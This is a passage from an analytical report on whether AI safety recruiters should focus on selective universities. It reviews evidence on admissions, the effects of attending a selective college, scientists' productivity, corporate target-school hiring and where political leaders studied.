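A research programme that takes applications from anywhere could provide better evidence. It could record each applicant's university, hide it from the people deciding admissions, and then compare the admission rates for each university. A university that sent 200 applicants might well supply more fellows than one that sent ten, but its admission rate would be higher only if its applicants were better on average.

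The public figures on MATS can't be used for this comparison because they give scholars' level of education but not their universities. MATS reports that of the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme, 48% were studying for a degree and 17% had a master's as their highest qualification.

Such data may exist. *MATS fellow selection*, a web page dated May 2026 with no named author or publisher, describes an analysis of about 2,200 applications for the summer 2026 programme. According to the page, an automated screen and scoring system reduced the field to about 600, and mentors made about 120 offers. The page is too poorly documented to rely on heavily, and its summary gives no results by university. But a data set of that size would allow a comparison of at least the universities that send the most applicants.

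A companion page, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, compares application data for three earlier cohorts with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The data included test scores and level of education, and for two cohorts also reviewers' scores. Together they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings (correlations of 0.28 to 0.58). The page's text gives a figure below 25% for every cohort, but its own table contradicts this. Each result comes from only 55 to 67 fellows, so the higher correlations may partly reflect chance. As with the Olympiad contestants, though, the correlations might be higher across all applicants. The same project reports that scores on a timed programming test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. A university's name could likewise help an applicant get in without predicting the quality of their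 research.

Pass rates alone would not settle the question, because applicants choose whether to apply. A strong student group might lower its university's pass rate by encouraging many hesitant students to apply, even though it added good people, or raise the rate by coaching its members on the application without making them better researchers. The programme could reduce this problem by asking applicants whether they belonged to a group and comparing only those who did not.

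The programme could also follow its fellows and ask reviewers who don't know their universities to judge their later research. If fellows from less selective universities did better than the rest, admissions reviewers might have held them to a higher standard. But a few brilliant people could raise one group's average even if the standard was the same for everyone, so it is fairer to compare only the fellows who barely got in. If those from less selective universities consistently did better work, the programme could improve its intake by admitting more applicants like them.

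Kairos's SPAR may be a better place for this test than MATS. It started on the Berkeley campus in spring 2023 with about a dozen projects, and by spring 2026 it offered more than 130. Students can take part from any country during their degrees, and they don't need research experience. A mentor with mentees from several universities could set them comparable work, and someone else could grade it without seeing their names. The results would still cover only students who had heard of SPAR and applied, so they would show how good each university's applicants were, but not how many suitable students there had never heard of the field.

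## Whether attending a selective university raises later achievement

Graduates of selective universities tend to earn more than other graduates, hold more senior jobs and, if they become scientists, publish more. This may be because of abilities they already had (a selection effect) or because they attended the university (a treatment effect). Economists have separated the two effects fairly well for income. There is less evidence on research output, and most of it concerns where scientists took their doctorates or found jobs, which happens after student groups recruit.

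### What admissions officers can see

Suppose two applicants have the same test scores and grades, but one has much stronger letters from teachers. A selective university admits that applicant, who later earns more than the other. A researcher who has only the scores and grades will attribute the whole difference in earnings to the university, even if the qualities the teachers described would have raised that applicant's pay anyway.

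Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, express the problem in two equations. A college admits an applicant if

a·X₁ + b·X₂ + luck > C

and the applicant's later earnings follow

log earnings = constant + d·S + e·X₁ + f·X₂ + chance

Researchers can see students' test scores, but only admissions officers see some other qualities, such as signs of motivation. Students with more of these qualities are more likely both to attend a selective college and to earn well, so studies that don't account for them overestimate the effect of attending one. Earlier studies, most of which had this weakness, found that students earned 3% to 7% more if their college's average SAT score was 100 points higher.

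### Students with the same offers

Dale and Krueger used colleges' admissions decisions as evidence about the qualities that admissions officers see in applicants but that are missing from researchers' data. If the University of Pennsylvania and Penn State both admit the same two students, admissions officers at both places have judged them good enough. If one student then goes to Penn and the other to Penn State, a difference in their earnings is more likely to come from the universities.

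Dale and Krueger's data covered 14,238 people who had entered one of 30 fairly selective colleges in 1976 and were working full time in 1995. They grouped people who had been accepted and rejected by equivalent colleges, and tried several rules for deciding which colleges were equivalent.

| Comparison | People | Extra earnings per 100 points of college SAT average | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
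| No adjustment for X₂ | 14,238 | 7.6% | ±3.1 points |
| Same decisions, colleges with similar SAT averages | 6,335 | −1.6% | ±4.3 points |
| Same decisions, exactly the same colleges | 2,330 | −10.6% | ±7.1 points |
| Same decisions, colleges in the same selectivity category | 9,202 | 0.4% | ±3.1 points |
| Adjusted for where people applied | 14,238 | −0.1% | ±3.5 points |

The method in the last row assumes that applicants know their own ability and reveal it by where they apply. Dale and Krueger's example is Steven Spielberg, who went to California State Long Beach after two leading film schools rejected him. Because the method can compare someone Penn admitted with someone Penn rejected, Dale and Krueger expected it to overstate the benefit of a selective college, if anything, but it still showed no benefit.

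*Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career* (Dale and Krueger, 2011), a follow-up, used government earnings records instead of survey answers. It followed the 1976 entrants from 1983 to 2007 and added people who entered college in 1989. The average effect on earnings, adjusted for where people had applied, was again generally indistinguishable from zero.

In the first study, students from low-income families did earn more if they had attended a more selective college. In the second, the benefit remained large for Black and Hispanic students and for those whose parents had less education. Other students may already have had the contacts and advice that a selective college provides, but neither study tested this.

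The method is weak because it relies on students who turned down a more selective college. Among those with more than one offer, 62% took the most selective, so the estimates depend heavily on why the other 38% did not. Some had good reasons. A future engineer, for example, had little to gain from Williams, which had no engineering major. If the people who turn down famous colleges are unusually promising, the method underestimates how much those colleges help their students. This may explain the result for exactly matched colleges, since a more selective college seems unlikely to cut earnings by a tenth. The economist Caroline Hoxby, quoted in the blog post *Hoxby vs. Dale-Krueger on the Selectivity Premium*, called the method "much less credible" than the alternatives.

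### Applicants on the waiting list

A newer study relies on the colleges' choices instead of the students'. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) linked admissions records to tax records and looked at applicants on the waiting lists of several Ivy-Plus colleges. These colleges put about 10% of applicants on the waiting list and later admitted 3.3% of those. By that stage, a college is often looking for someone to fill a particular gap, such as a student from a certain region or a player for the orchestra.

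The comparison is fair only if the applicants admitted from the waiting list were no more promising than those left on it. Chetty and colleagues tested this by looking at other Ivy-Plus colleges' decisions on the same applicants. An applicant admitted by one of these colleges in the ordinary round had a 50% chance of admission at another, while an applicant rejected outright had a chance below 10%. But applicants admitted from a waiting list were no more likely to get into other Ivy-Plus colleges than those rejected from it.

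The two groups did differ in that those admitted were more likely to come from very rich families or to have a parent who had attended the college. Chetty and colleagues repeated the analysis without these applicants or recruited athletes, and the results hardly changed.

People admitted from the list were about five percentage points more likely to be in the top 1% of earners at age 33, but too few had reached that age for a precise estimate. Chetty and colleagues therefore used each person's employer or graduate school at 25 to predict their chance of reaching the top 1% by 33. They also adjusted for the many rejected applicants who went to another Ivy-Plus college. The table gives their estimates of how the same students would do at an Ivy-Plus college and at an average highly selective state flagship, a group that includes Berkeley and Michigan.

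| Outcome | At a state flagship | At an Ivy-Plus college |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reach the top 1% of earners | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| Attends an elite graduate school | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| Works at a prestigious firm | 8.0% | 24.5% |

Attending a selective university had a small and statistically insignificant effect on people's average position in the income distribution. The 2023 draft reported that it raised the chance of having a top 1% income at 33 by about 60%, which the published version (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) lowered to 50%.

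The tripling in employment at prestigious firms is good evidence that Ivy-Plus colleges help their graduates get hired at such firms, but weak evidence about what those graduates achieve there. A firm counts as prestigious if it employs unusually many Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally high wages. Chetty and colleagues leave out each student's own college when they calculate this, but a firm that prefers Ivy-Plus graduates in general will still qualify.

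Ivy-Plus graduates are more likely than flagship graduates to reach top incomes and attend elite graduate schools. Chetty and colleagues attribute about 60% of this gap to the colleges and about 40% to the students they select. 11.7% of Ivy-Plus students go on to an elite graduate school. The 60% estimate implies that 6.2% of them would have done so had they attended a flagship, compared with about 2.5% of actual flagship students.

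### Why average earnings barely change

The two sets of results are compatible, because Dale and Krueger measured average earnings and the large effects are at the top. Suppose a university moves 5% of its students from the 90th percentile of income to the 99th and doesn't affect the rest. Their average rank rises by less than half a percentile, but the number in the top 1% may rise by half.

Chetty and colleagues checked this by applying Dale and Krueger's approach to their own data. Among students with the same offers, the predicted chance of reaching the top 1% was about four percentage points higher for those who chose an Ivy-Plus college over a flagship. This was close to the estimate from the waiting lists. The effect on average earnings was again small.

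Dale and Krueger's original survey could hardly have detected this. Its highest income option was "more than $200,000", and they assigned the same value to everyone who chose it. They also measured colleges by average SAT score, which is only weakly related to graduates' earnings within this selective group.

The gap between Ivy-Plus and flagship students widens at higher incomes. Compared with flagship students who had similar test scores and backgrounds, Ivy-Plus students were 1.4 times as likely to have incomes between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles at age 33, and nearly four times as likely to have incomes above the 99.99th. If impact is heavy-tailed, these results matter more than average earnings. But a university can raise a student's chance of a very high income by introducing them to an investment firm, which won't make them a better researcher.

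The benefit also depends on where else a student could have gone. Admission to an Ivy-Plus college did almost nothing for students whose alternatives were about as good at getting graduates into the top 1%. A Californian whose fallback is Berkeley therefore has less to gain than a Pennsylvanian whose fallback is Penn State. In Texas, students admitted to the same public universities did about equally well whichever one they chose.

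### Admission cutoffs in Chile and the United States

Some universities admit everyone above a certain score and nobody below it. Applicants who just pass and those who just miss are nearly identical on average, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to admission.

*Elite Colleges and Upward Mobility to Top Jobs and Top Incomes* (Zimmerman, 2019) used admission cutoffs to study business-focused degrees at Chile's two most selective universities. The 1.8% of college students admitted to these programmes went on to hold 41% of senior management posts and board seats at listed companies. Admission raised the number of these positions a student later held by 44%, and the chance of an income in the top 0.1% by 51%.

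All of this gain went to men from expensive private schools. Women, and men from other schools, had no detectable gain, although their scores were similar. Zimmerman's evidence suggests that contacts may have been part of the reason. Admission made privately schooled men more likely to lead the same companies as classmates from similar schools. If the teaching were responsible, they should also have become more likely to lead the same companies as people who took the same degree a few years earlier or later, but they did not. In medicine, by contrast, women and less wealthy men gained a lot from admission to a selective programme.

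In *Elite Universities and the Intergenerational Transmission of Human and Social Capital*, Barrios-Fernández, Neilson and Zimmerman (2024) found that when people of lower social status got into these programmes, their children were more likely to attend high-status schools and have high-status friends. The children's academic achievement did not change.

Jack Mountjoy studied students who narrowly got into US public universities. Their earnings rose by similar amounts whether the university was more or less selective, and attending any university mattered more than attending a more selective one. American cutoff studies often find larger effects on average earnings than Dale and Krueger did. Chetty and colleagues explain that many of these studies compare a four-year university with a two-year college, whereas Dale and Krueger compared selective colleges with one another.

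The findings differ on who benefits most. Dale and Krueger found gains for disadvantaged students, Zimmerman found them for privileged men, and Chetty and colleagues found similar gains at every level of family income. They measured different outcomes in different places, so recruiters can't assume that selective universities help poor students more or less than rich ones.

### Where scientists trained and where they work

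The evidence closest to AI safety comes from computer science. Way, Morgan and colleagues (*Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, 2019) traced 2,453 professors at all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada to learn whether a professor's output depended more on the department that trained them or the one that employed them.

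The study first matched professors who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at departments that differed in prestige. In 359 such pairs, the professors with the more prestigious doctorates did not publish more papers in their first five years on the job. They did receive about 300 more citations on average, based on 129 pairs.

They then matched 194 pairs of researchers who had similar training and had published about the same amount before being hired. On average, the one with the more prestigious job published 5.1 more papers in five years and received 344 more citations. A few very large differences raised the citation average, and the median difference was 112.

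Way and colleagues concluded that most of leading departments' advantage in productivity came from working conditions. Professors at a department ten places higher in the ranking had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they started, which suggests that leading departments did not simply hire people who were already more productive. These departments also did not push out more of their less productive staff, since professors left at similar rates everywhere.

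In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) attributed that greater productivity mainly to labour. They studied 78,802 professors in many fields at 262 American universities and found that prestigious universities have more funded graduate students and postdocs. A professor with ten of them will be an author on more papers than a professor with two, even if everyone in both groups works at the same rate. According to *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), Zhang and colleagues also studied 778 professors who had changed jobs, pairing those who moved to places with more available labour with those who moved to places with less.

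This weakens one kind of evidence for the heavy tail. The top 1% of career scientists write 4% of the papers partly because of the size of their research groups. Group size may also explain some of the difference in citations, although *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* reports a larger gap in citations than in papers. Across six scientific and technical fields, researchers at elite institutions had published only 8.5% more papers by mid-career than researchers elsewhere, but had received 62% more citations. Either better work or more attention to work from famous institutions would explain the citation gap.

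Way and colleagues' results on where researchers trained are less secure than their results on where researchers work. Someone from a little-known doctoral programme who wins a post at a leading department is probably exceptional, so comparing that person with an ordinary graduate of a famous programme could hide a benefit of the famous programme. The study also leaves out everyone who never became a professor. Hiring committees, like admissions officers, read letters and meet candidates, so they may recognise promise that doesn't yet show in a publication record.

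A comparison of American-trained and foreign-trained professors in the United States has a similar limitation. Foreign-trained professors publish more papers in the most-cited 1%, but *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) reports that 96% of this gap disappears among professors of the same rank at the same university, in the same field and year. Working conditions could explain this, but so could consistent hiring, since a department that holds everyone to the same standard will hire people who perform similarly wherever they trained.

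Some researchers put more weight on character. *The European research elite* (2025) compared academics in 11 countries and found that institutional conditions were weak predictors of who was among the most productive. It interprets this as support for the "sacred spark" theory, which holds that some scientists have a stronger inner drive wherever they work. But the study is weaker evidence about working conditions than the matched pairs, because it relied on academics' attitudes, behaviour and perceptions and did not follow people from one workplace to another.

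Early mentors may also matter. *Birth of prominent scientists* reports that researchers who began by publishing with a highly productive scientist later wrote about 27% more papers a year than others, and those who began with the leader of a top research group wrote 38% more. Leading scientists choose whom they work with, so selection must account for part of the difference.

### Why a few universities train most professors

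Doctoral prestige is more clearly linked to getting an academic job than to productivity in it. In *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined 295,089 professors at American universities between 2011 and 2020. Of those with American doctorates, 80% had trained at 20.4% of universities, and the size of the universities did not explain this. Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford had together trained almost 14%. CEA never made Michigan or Wisconsin a focus university. Professors who trained at universities that produce few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in any given year.

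A fair system could produce this pattern, even though it looks like favouritism. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* uses a simulation to show that a high hiring standard can turn a small difference in average productivity into a large difference in hiring. Suppose productivity follows a bell curve in two doctoral programmes, and departments hire the top 1% of one and the top 6% of the other. If departments apply the same standard to everyone, the programmes' averages need to differ by only about 0.8 standard deviations.

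The argument works best when jobs are very scarce. If departments hired 10% of one programme's graduates and 60% of the other's, the two groups' average ability would have to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is a large gap. Hiring figures alone therefore can't show whether prestige or ability got someone the job.

There is some evidence from archaeology that prestige matters. Shott (2022), in *Merit and placement in the American faculty hierarchy*, found that archaeologists at higher- and lower-ranked departments had similar publication records around the time of their first job. Differences appeared later, mostly among the most and least productive. Shott attributes this to cumulative advantage.

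### What a recruiter would be paying for

To the extent that selection explains graduates' success, the university's name is a sign of qualities students already had when they were admitted. A funder could instead test for those qualities directly, by setting a research exercise open to students anywhere and supporting those who did best.

Such a test would have to capture what admissions officers already know. Chetty and colleagues found that Ivy-Plus applicants with above-median academic ratings were 6.7 percentage points more likely than others to attend an elite graduate school, after adjusting for the college they went to. That gap is slightly larger than the 5.5-point increase they estimated from attending an Ivy-Plus college. But admissions officers also reward qualities that rich applicants are more likely to have, which a test of research ability could ignore.

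To the extent that attendance itself helps, a graduate of a selective university is a better recruit than an equally able person from elsewhere, at least for some jobs. Contacts like those Zimmerman studied could help someone raise money or influence a government, but they would be less useful for designing experiments on language models. If scientists benefit mainly from the staff and colleagues that come with a job, a funder can provide those to a graduate of any university by paying for a research post or a good mentor.

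If attending a selective university does raise later achievement, that can be a reason to recruit elsewhere. A student at an Ivy-Plus college already has a better chance of getting into an elite graduate school or working for a prestigious employer, so a student group's fellowship may add little to their prospects. An equally able student with fewer opportunities could gain more from the same fellowship. A funder might therefore have more counterfactual impact at a less selective university, even if its graduates achieve less on average.

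Prestige can also improve the measures used to judge researchers. Wapman and colleagues cite research showing that papers from prestigious institutions are more likely to be accepted when reviewers can see who wrote them. If a funder uses publications, citations and famous employers to identify promising people, and then finds that many of them attended selective universities, it has partly measured the help those universities gave them.

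An AI safety funder wants to know whether attending a selective university makes people's research more original or makes them better at AI safety work. None of these studies measures either effect, and the incomes, jobs, papers and citations they do measure are imperfect substitutes. The waiting-list method could in principle show whether attendance makes people better at AI safety work, but an Ivy-Plus college admits only about one in 300 of its applicants from the list, and very few of those people will work in the field.

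## Target-school recruiting in consulting, finance and technology

Many employers concentrate on target schools, a short list of universities that they visit in person and whose students can get interviews more easily. Large employers have been choosing among campuses for much longer than AI safety funders have. Weinstein (2017), in *Employer Screening Costs, Recruiting Strategies, and Labor Market Outcomes*, traces campus recruiting to Westinghouse Electric in the late 1800s. Weinstein also cites a 2014 survey of 275 firms in which 77% interviewed students on campus, and those interviews produced 59% of all the firms' new hires.

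Weinstein, an economist, studied finance and consulting firms, and the sociologist Lauren Rivera studied banks, consultancies and law firms. Neither studied technology companies, whose work is closer to AI safety research.

### From the campus list to the job offer

Weinstein interviewed consulting staff and university careers advisers about how firms recruit. A consulting firm assigns each target school a team of human resources staff and consultants who recently graduated from that university. The team holds events on campus during the semester and returns for first-round interviews. Students at the school apply directly to the team. Everyone else applies through a general online form, and firms rarely hire anyone that way.

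At one firm, the team has a fixed number of interview slots for the campus. Each member rates every application on test scores, grades, courses and activities, and the team averages the ratings. Members know the university well enough to give extra credit for good grades in hard courses. They quickly agree on the strongest and weakest applicants and spend longer on those in between. Students who do well in the first interview go on to a second at one of the firm's offices. An applicant from another university therefore misses the events and the reserved slots, and has no reader who can interpret the transcript.

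Rivera's book *Pedigree* (2015) calls this a "sponsored contest", because anyone may apply but firms seriously consider only people from the universities on their lists. According to Minding the Campus' review, *Why Elite Students Get Elite Jobs* (2015), a firm has a few core schools it has had ties with for decades and a second list it relies on less. RecruitingDaily says firms have three to five core schools, which supply almost all their entry-level hires. Firms also make large gifts to universities in return for access to students, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Pedigree*.

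### What recruiters said a degree told them

Rivera's *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012) draws on interviews she conducted between 2006 and 2008 with 120 people who hired for leading investment banks, law firms and consultancies, 40 from each industry. She also spent nine months as an unpaid recruiting intern at a firm she calls Holt Halliday. She could not sit in on job interviews, but she questioned interviewers right afterwards and attended the meetings where they chose whom to hire.

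Bet On It's *How Elite Firms Hire* quotes Lauren Rivera's earlier paper on how these firms read résumés. Busy employees read them, often in taxis and planes, and spent between ten seconds and four minutes on each applicant. Only about 15% looked at cover letters. Many relied heavily on the university's name and drew a sharp line between four universities and all the others, including Berkeley, which they did not consider prestigious.

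These recruiters valued a famous university for its admissions standards and thought little of its teaching, which some called "useless". They were relying on a judgement that an admissions office had made years before. The third premise of the argument for AI safety recruiting relies on the same kind of judgement. Some recruiters also took attendance at a less famous university as a sign of poor judgement, though a student might have chosen it to save money. About a third of recruiters ignored prestige, and they were less likely than the others to have attended a top university.

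Rivera (2011), in *Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion*, reports that after looking for a famous degree, firms screened applicants on their leisure pursuits, preferring activities that took years of commitment. Stanford CIS describes this as a "double filter" on social class, because selective universities have already rewarded the same activities in admissions.

In interviews, recruiters looked for "fit", meaning that a candidate shared their colleagues' leisure interests, background and manner. More than half called it the most important criterion at that stage, ahead of analytical thinking. About four-fifths used some version of the "airplane test", asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate. One candidate at Holt spoke well and did well on the business problem the firm set, but an interviewer argued against a second interview because he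 liked 18th-century literature and avant-garde film and seemed "too intellectual", and the firm did not invite him back.

Recruiters defended the criterion by pointing to their long hours together, and hoped that people who fitted in would stay longer. They also described the work as "not rocket science" and expected to train new hires. Minding the Campus suggests that the job may require ease with high-status clients, though Rivera's recruiters judged that separately, as "polish". Law firms' interviews consisted entirely of informal conversation, even though new lawyers have less contact with clients than new bankers or consultants do.

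Rivera concluded that concerns about fit often outweighed concerns about productivity. But the study did not follow the new hires into their jobs, so it can't show how much talent the firms lost by hiring this way.

### Costs per campus and costs per applicant

A campus visit costs about the same whether 50 or 500 suitable students study there, which favours universities with many suitable students, including large public ones. The proportion of suitable students also matters, because someone has to assess every applicant, including the unsuitable ones.

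Weinstein's model separates the two. Suppose a share p of a university's students are suitable and each applicant costs c to assess. The firm expects z applicants and assesses them one at a time until it finds a suitable one. If that person is worth v to the firm and earns a wage w, then

expected profit = (1 − e^(−pz)) × (v − w − c/p)

The first bracket is the chance that at least one suitable person applies. In the second, c/p is the average cost of finding a suitable person. In the earlier invented example, 50% of students at the private university and 8% at the state university pass the lower bar, so the firm would have to assess an average of two applicants at the private university and 12.5 at the state university to find one who is suitable.

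If assessment cost nothing, c/p would disappear and p would matter only through pz, the expected number of suitable applicants. The state university would then be slightly more attractive, with 640 suitable students to the private one's 550. When c is positive, no firm recruits below a certain density of suitable applicants.

To test the model, Weinstein used the websites of 39 finance and consulting firms to record which of about 350 universities each visited. Firms mostly hire for each office from its own region, so a university should attract fewer recruiters if it has more selective neighbours. Penn State and Texas A&M are about the same size and had almost equal shares of students with high mathematics scores (17.1% and 16.5%). But Penn State ranked 70th in its region by this measure, while Texas A&M ranked 28th. The consultancy Bain recruited at Texas A&M but not at Penn State.

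The pattern held more widely. In the version of the study Weinstein published in 2018, a university of median selectivity was twice as likely to attract a consulting firm if it ranked better in its region. Whether a university is on a target list therefore depends on nearby universities as well as its own students.

If a suitable hire is worth $50,000 more in finance or consulting than in another job, assessing one applicant costs an estimated $6,000 at most. The cost is high partly because consultants who bill clients at high rates do the interviewing. In a simulation in the 2018 version, halving the cost raised the share of hires from outside the most selective quarter of universities by 27%. That result gives employers a reason to look for cheaper tests before they add campuses.

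### How much the name says once employers know more

An ideal study would test whether a university's name still predicts job performance among graduates who did equally well on a work sample. The nearest evidence comes from Colombia and concerns pay. *The Big Sort* (MacLeod, Riehl and colleagues, 2017) measured a college's reputation by the average admission score of its graduates. Colombia introduced a college exit exam in stages, which gave employers a new sign of each graduate's skill. The extra pay associated with a college's reputation then fell, while that associated with a graduate's own admission score rose.

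This suggests employers had used a college's name partly as a substitute for information about the individual. However, reputation was also associated with faster earnings growth, so it may reflect what colleges add as well as whom they admit.

Another study measured performance directly, following 28,339 students from 294 universities for two months as they worked in international teams on consulting projects for real clients. The researchers wrote in the NZ Herald that performance improved by only 1.9% for every 1,000 places in a world ranking of universities, after adjustment for age, gender and year of study. Students from a top university did 19% better than those from an average one about 10,000 places lower, but most employers choose among applicants whose universities are much closer in rank. The researchers advised employers to add tests of the skills a job requires, and to choose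 the right students from lower-ranked universities over just anyone from a famous one.

These are averages from ordinary business projects, and they are weak evidence of who will do exceptional research. A test is also useful only if it measures something the work requires. In the MATS data, for example, scores on the timed programming test had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings.

### Open applications and the return to short lists

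For some years employers seemed to be moving away from target schools. In 2016 Goldman Sachs announced that it would stop holding first-round interviews on selective campuses and would instead ask applicants from every university to record a video interview. By August 2021 the recruiting-software company RippleMatch (2021) was advising employers how to balance target schools with "school-agnostic" recruiting. NAICU's *Don't Say 'Elite'* (2024) quotes a line from McKinsey's careers page, "We hire people, not degrees".

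McKinsey has since removed that line and now holds in-person events at a short list of 20 universities, according to *'Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA' in hiring* (Angelo, 2026). GE Appliances used to visit 45 to 50 universities a year and now visits 15. In a 2025 survey of more than 150 companies by the research firm Veris Insights, 26% recruited exclusively from a short list of schools, up from 17% in 2022. Most of the others also had target schools but accepted applications from elsewhere.

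Travel to many campuses is expensive, and companies that want people in the office have gone back to favouring nearby universities. The financial technology firm Bill, for example, concentrates on colleges near its offices in California and Utah. The Dangerous Economist's *Elite Colleges Are Back at the Top of the List for Company* (2026), which excerpts a Wall Street Journal report on the same survey, adds that 31% of employers made diversity a priority in choosing campuses in 2025, down from nearly 60% in 2022.

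Recruiters also told Angelo that AI-written résumés look alike, so some recruiters rely on the university's name instead. The problem was still growing in the autumn of 2026, when LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, said that job seekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic and that employers found it harder to know "who can actually do the job" (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*).

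Small firms have the same difficulty. John Hempton's investment firm ignored the usual credentials and gave a short interview to anyone who had a reasonable claim to a job and had personalised their CV. Hempton (2026) argues in *AI and hiring* that AI is making it harder for employers to find good staff. Applicants can use AI to personalise a CV in seconds, so a rule like Hempton's no longer keeps the number of interviews manageable.

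In Weinstein's terms, AI both raises and lowers c. Automated interviews make it cheaper to assess someone, and 63% of American job seekers have now had one, according to a 2026 report that Burleigh cites. But employers now learn less from a polished résumé, so they have to spend more to learn as much about an applicant. Weinstein expected cheaper screening to spread recruiting to more universities. So far, more firms have narrowed their lists, though the survey can't separate the effect of AI from the other causes.

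Only 6% of the campus recruiting teams in Yello's *2026 State of Campus Recruiting Report* (2026) were very confident that they could measure the return on their spending. The move back to short lists of schools therefore does not prove that the lists work.

### Selecting students and changing their plans

An AI safety group does some of the same work as a corporate recruiter. It has to book the room, buy dinner and lead the discussion regardless of who turns up, and it has to work out which members are promising. When assessing each person takes hours and a 21-year-old has hardly any record, it makes sense to look where a high proportion of students are promising. Corporate practice supports the funders' strategy to that extent.

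But employers choose among students who already want the job. More than 70% of Harvard seniors typically apply to investment banks or consultancies, according to Minding the Campus. A student group, by contrast, tries to change what its members want to do. If students come at random, a share p of them are suitable, and the group persuades a share q of those, an organiser has to work with an average of 1/(pq) students for each recruit. The group at the hypothetical state university would match the one at the private university only if it persuaded about six times the share of its suitable students.

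Real gaps in density are often smaller. In the SAT figures above, the share of students with at least 700 in mathematics is between 1.4 and 2.6 times as high at MIT as at Michigan, so a modest difference in q could outweigh that gap. The gap is far larger among the leaders in the Putnam Competition. Corporate recruiting is not evidence about q, which may well be lower at universities where banks and consultancies recruit the same students. In Weinstein's model, a firm at a less selective university faces less competition, so it gets more applicants and can pay them less. The first AI safety group at an overlooked university might have a similar advantage.

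Persuading students also takes longer than selecting them. A company can send a video interview to any student in the country, but a student group relies on weekly dinners, retreats and friendships to persuade people. Better online tests therefore weaken an employer's reason for visiting campuses more than they weaken a funder's reason for paying for student groups. This is an argument for meeting students in person at Penn State as much as at Princeton.

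A consultancy that wants 20 competent trainees can hire them from a few campuses and lose little by overlooking an equally able student elsewhere. An AI safety funder that recruits the same way could lose far more if research talent is heavy-tailed.

Rivera's findings on fit suggest a risk when AI safety groups recommend members to research programmes. The organisers have often become friends with members by then, and could easily favour people whose company they enjoy, as Holt's interviewers did, while believing that they were choosing the best researchers.

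## Recruiting students who may later hold power

The influence premise concerns students who will go on to run governments, companies and foundations, whether or not they could do research. CEA openly relied on it when it chose its focus universities mainly for their record of producing influential graduates. For this purpose, a funder only needs to know where future leaders study, so it hardly matters whether a university just attracts them or, as the waiting-list study suggests, also helps to make them.

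### Where American leaders studied

In 2024 Jonathan Wai and colleagues published a study of about 26,000 prominent Americans in 30 groups, including members of Congress, Fortune 500 chief executives, bestselling writers and Nobel prize winners. More than half had attended one of 34 "elite" institutions, whose graduates make up less than 1% of the population, according to AEI's *Employers Should Drop Hiring Preferences for “Elite 34” Colleges* (2024). The 34 are the Ivy League, other very selective private universities, leading liberal arts colleges and a few public flagships. (A flagship is usually a state's most prestigious public university.)

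This average combines groups with very different shares. Chetty, Deming and Friedman report that the 12 Ivy-Plus universities alone account for more than 10% of Fortune 500 chief executives, a quarter of senators, half of Rhodes scholars and three-quarters of the Supreme Court justices appointed in the past half-century.

The choice of groups also affects the average. In *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America's Leaders*, Andy Smarick (2025), who has worked in the White House and in state government, objects that Wai and colleagues included Congress and the federal courts but left out state legislative leaders and judges on the highest state courts. They also counted World Economic Forum attendees. Smarick points out that the group with the highest share of Harvard graduates, at nearly 50%, was Harvard's own faculty.

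In *Publics and Place*, Smarick (2024) looked up the degrees of state officials and of senior lawyers at each state's top firms. The table compares these with the degrees of US Supreme Court justices. It leaves out the one governor and 21 legislative leaders without a four-year degree.

| Position | First degree from an Ivy-Plus university | First degree from a public flagship |
|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court justices | 78% | 0% |
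| State attorneys general | 18% | 32% |
| Governors | 16% | at least 28% |
| State supreme court justices | 15% | 31% |
| Leading lawyers, average state | 10% | 33% |
| State education chiefs | 6% | 16% |
| State legislative leaders | 4% | 28% |

Flagships have produced more leaders than Ivy-Plus universities in every state-level position, but they also have far more students. If the 50 flagships average 20,000 undergraduates, they have about 12 times as many as the Ivy-Plus universities, which have roughly 80,000 in total. Flagships produced about twice as many state justices and seven times as many legislative leaders. An Ivy-Plus student was therefore more likely than a flagship student to reach either position, although the figure for legislative leaders is based on only four Ivy-Plus graduates.

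National averages are a poor guide to any one state, because state leaders tend to study near home. Most supreme court justices in Mississippi and Wyoming graduated from their own state's flagship university. In 18 states, none of the officials Smarick studied had an Ivy-Plus first degree, while in California and Connecticut nearly half did. A funder who wants influence in California, where OpenAI is based, has good reason to recruit at Stanford, but recruiting there would do little to gain influence in Mississippi. An organiser also could not expect to meet many future state leaders on any single campus. The 102 legislative leaders with degrees came from 87 institutions, none of which had produced more than two.

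Smarick suspects that Ivy-Plus graduates are overrepresented in national positions partly because of affinity bias, the tendency to choose people like oneself. Supreme Court justices with Ivy-Plus degrees, for example, have hired more Ivy-Plus clerks than other justices have. If this is common, an Ivy-Plus degree predicts power better than it predicts ability. Lists of leaders would then be weak evidence of where talent is, but still useful to a funder looking for influence.

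Even at these universities, very few students reach the highest offices. Ivy-Plus graduates hold a quarter of the Senate's seats, or 25. If senators serve for 12 years on average, about two of these graduates join the Senate each year. The universities enroll about 20,000 new students a year, so roughly one student in 10,000 becomes a senator. The groups in CEA's pilot averaged about 24 course graduates each in 2025. At that rate, a group whose members were typical of their campus would produce a senator about every 400 years. If its members were ten times as likely as their classmates to become senators, it would still produce one only every 40 years. The influence premise is more plausible for the thousands of less prominent jobs in which people draft laws, manage budgets or advise ministers.

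### Where British leaders studied

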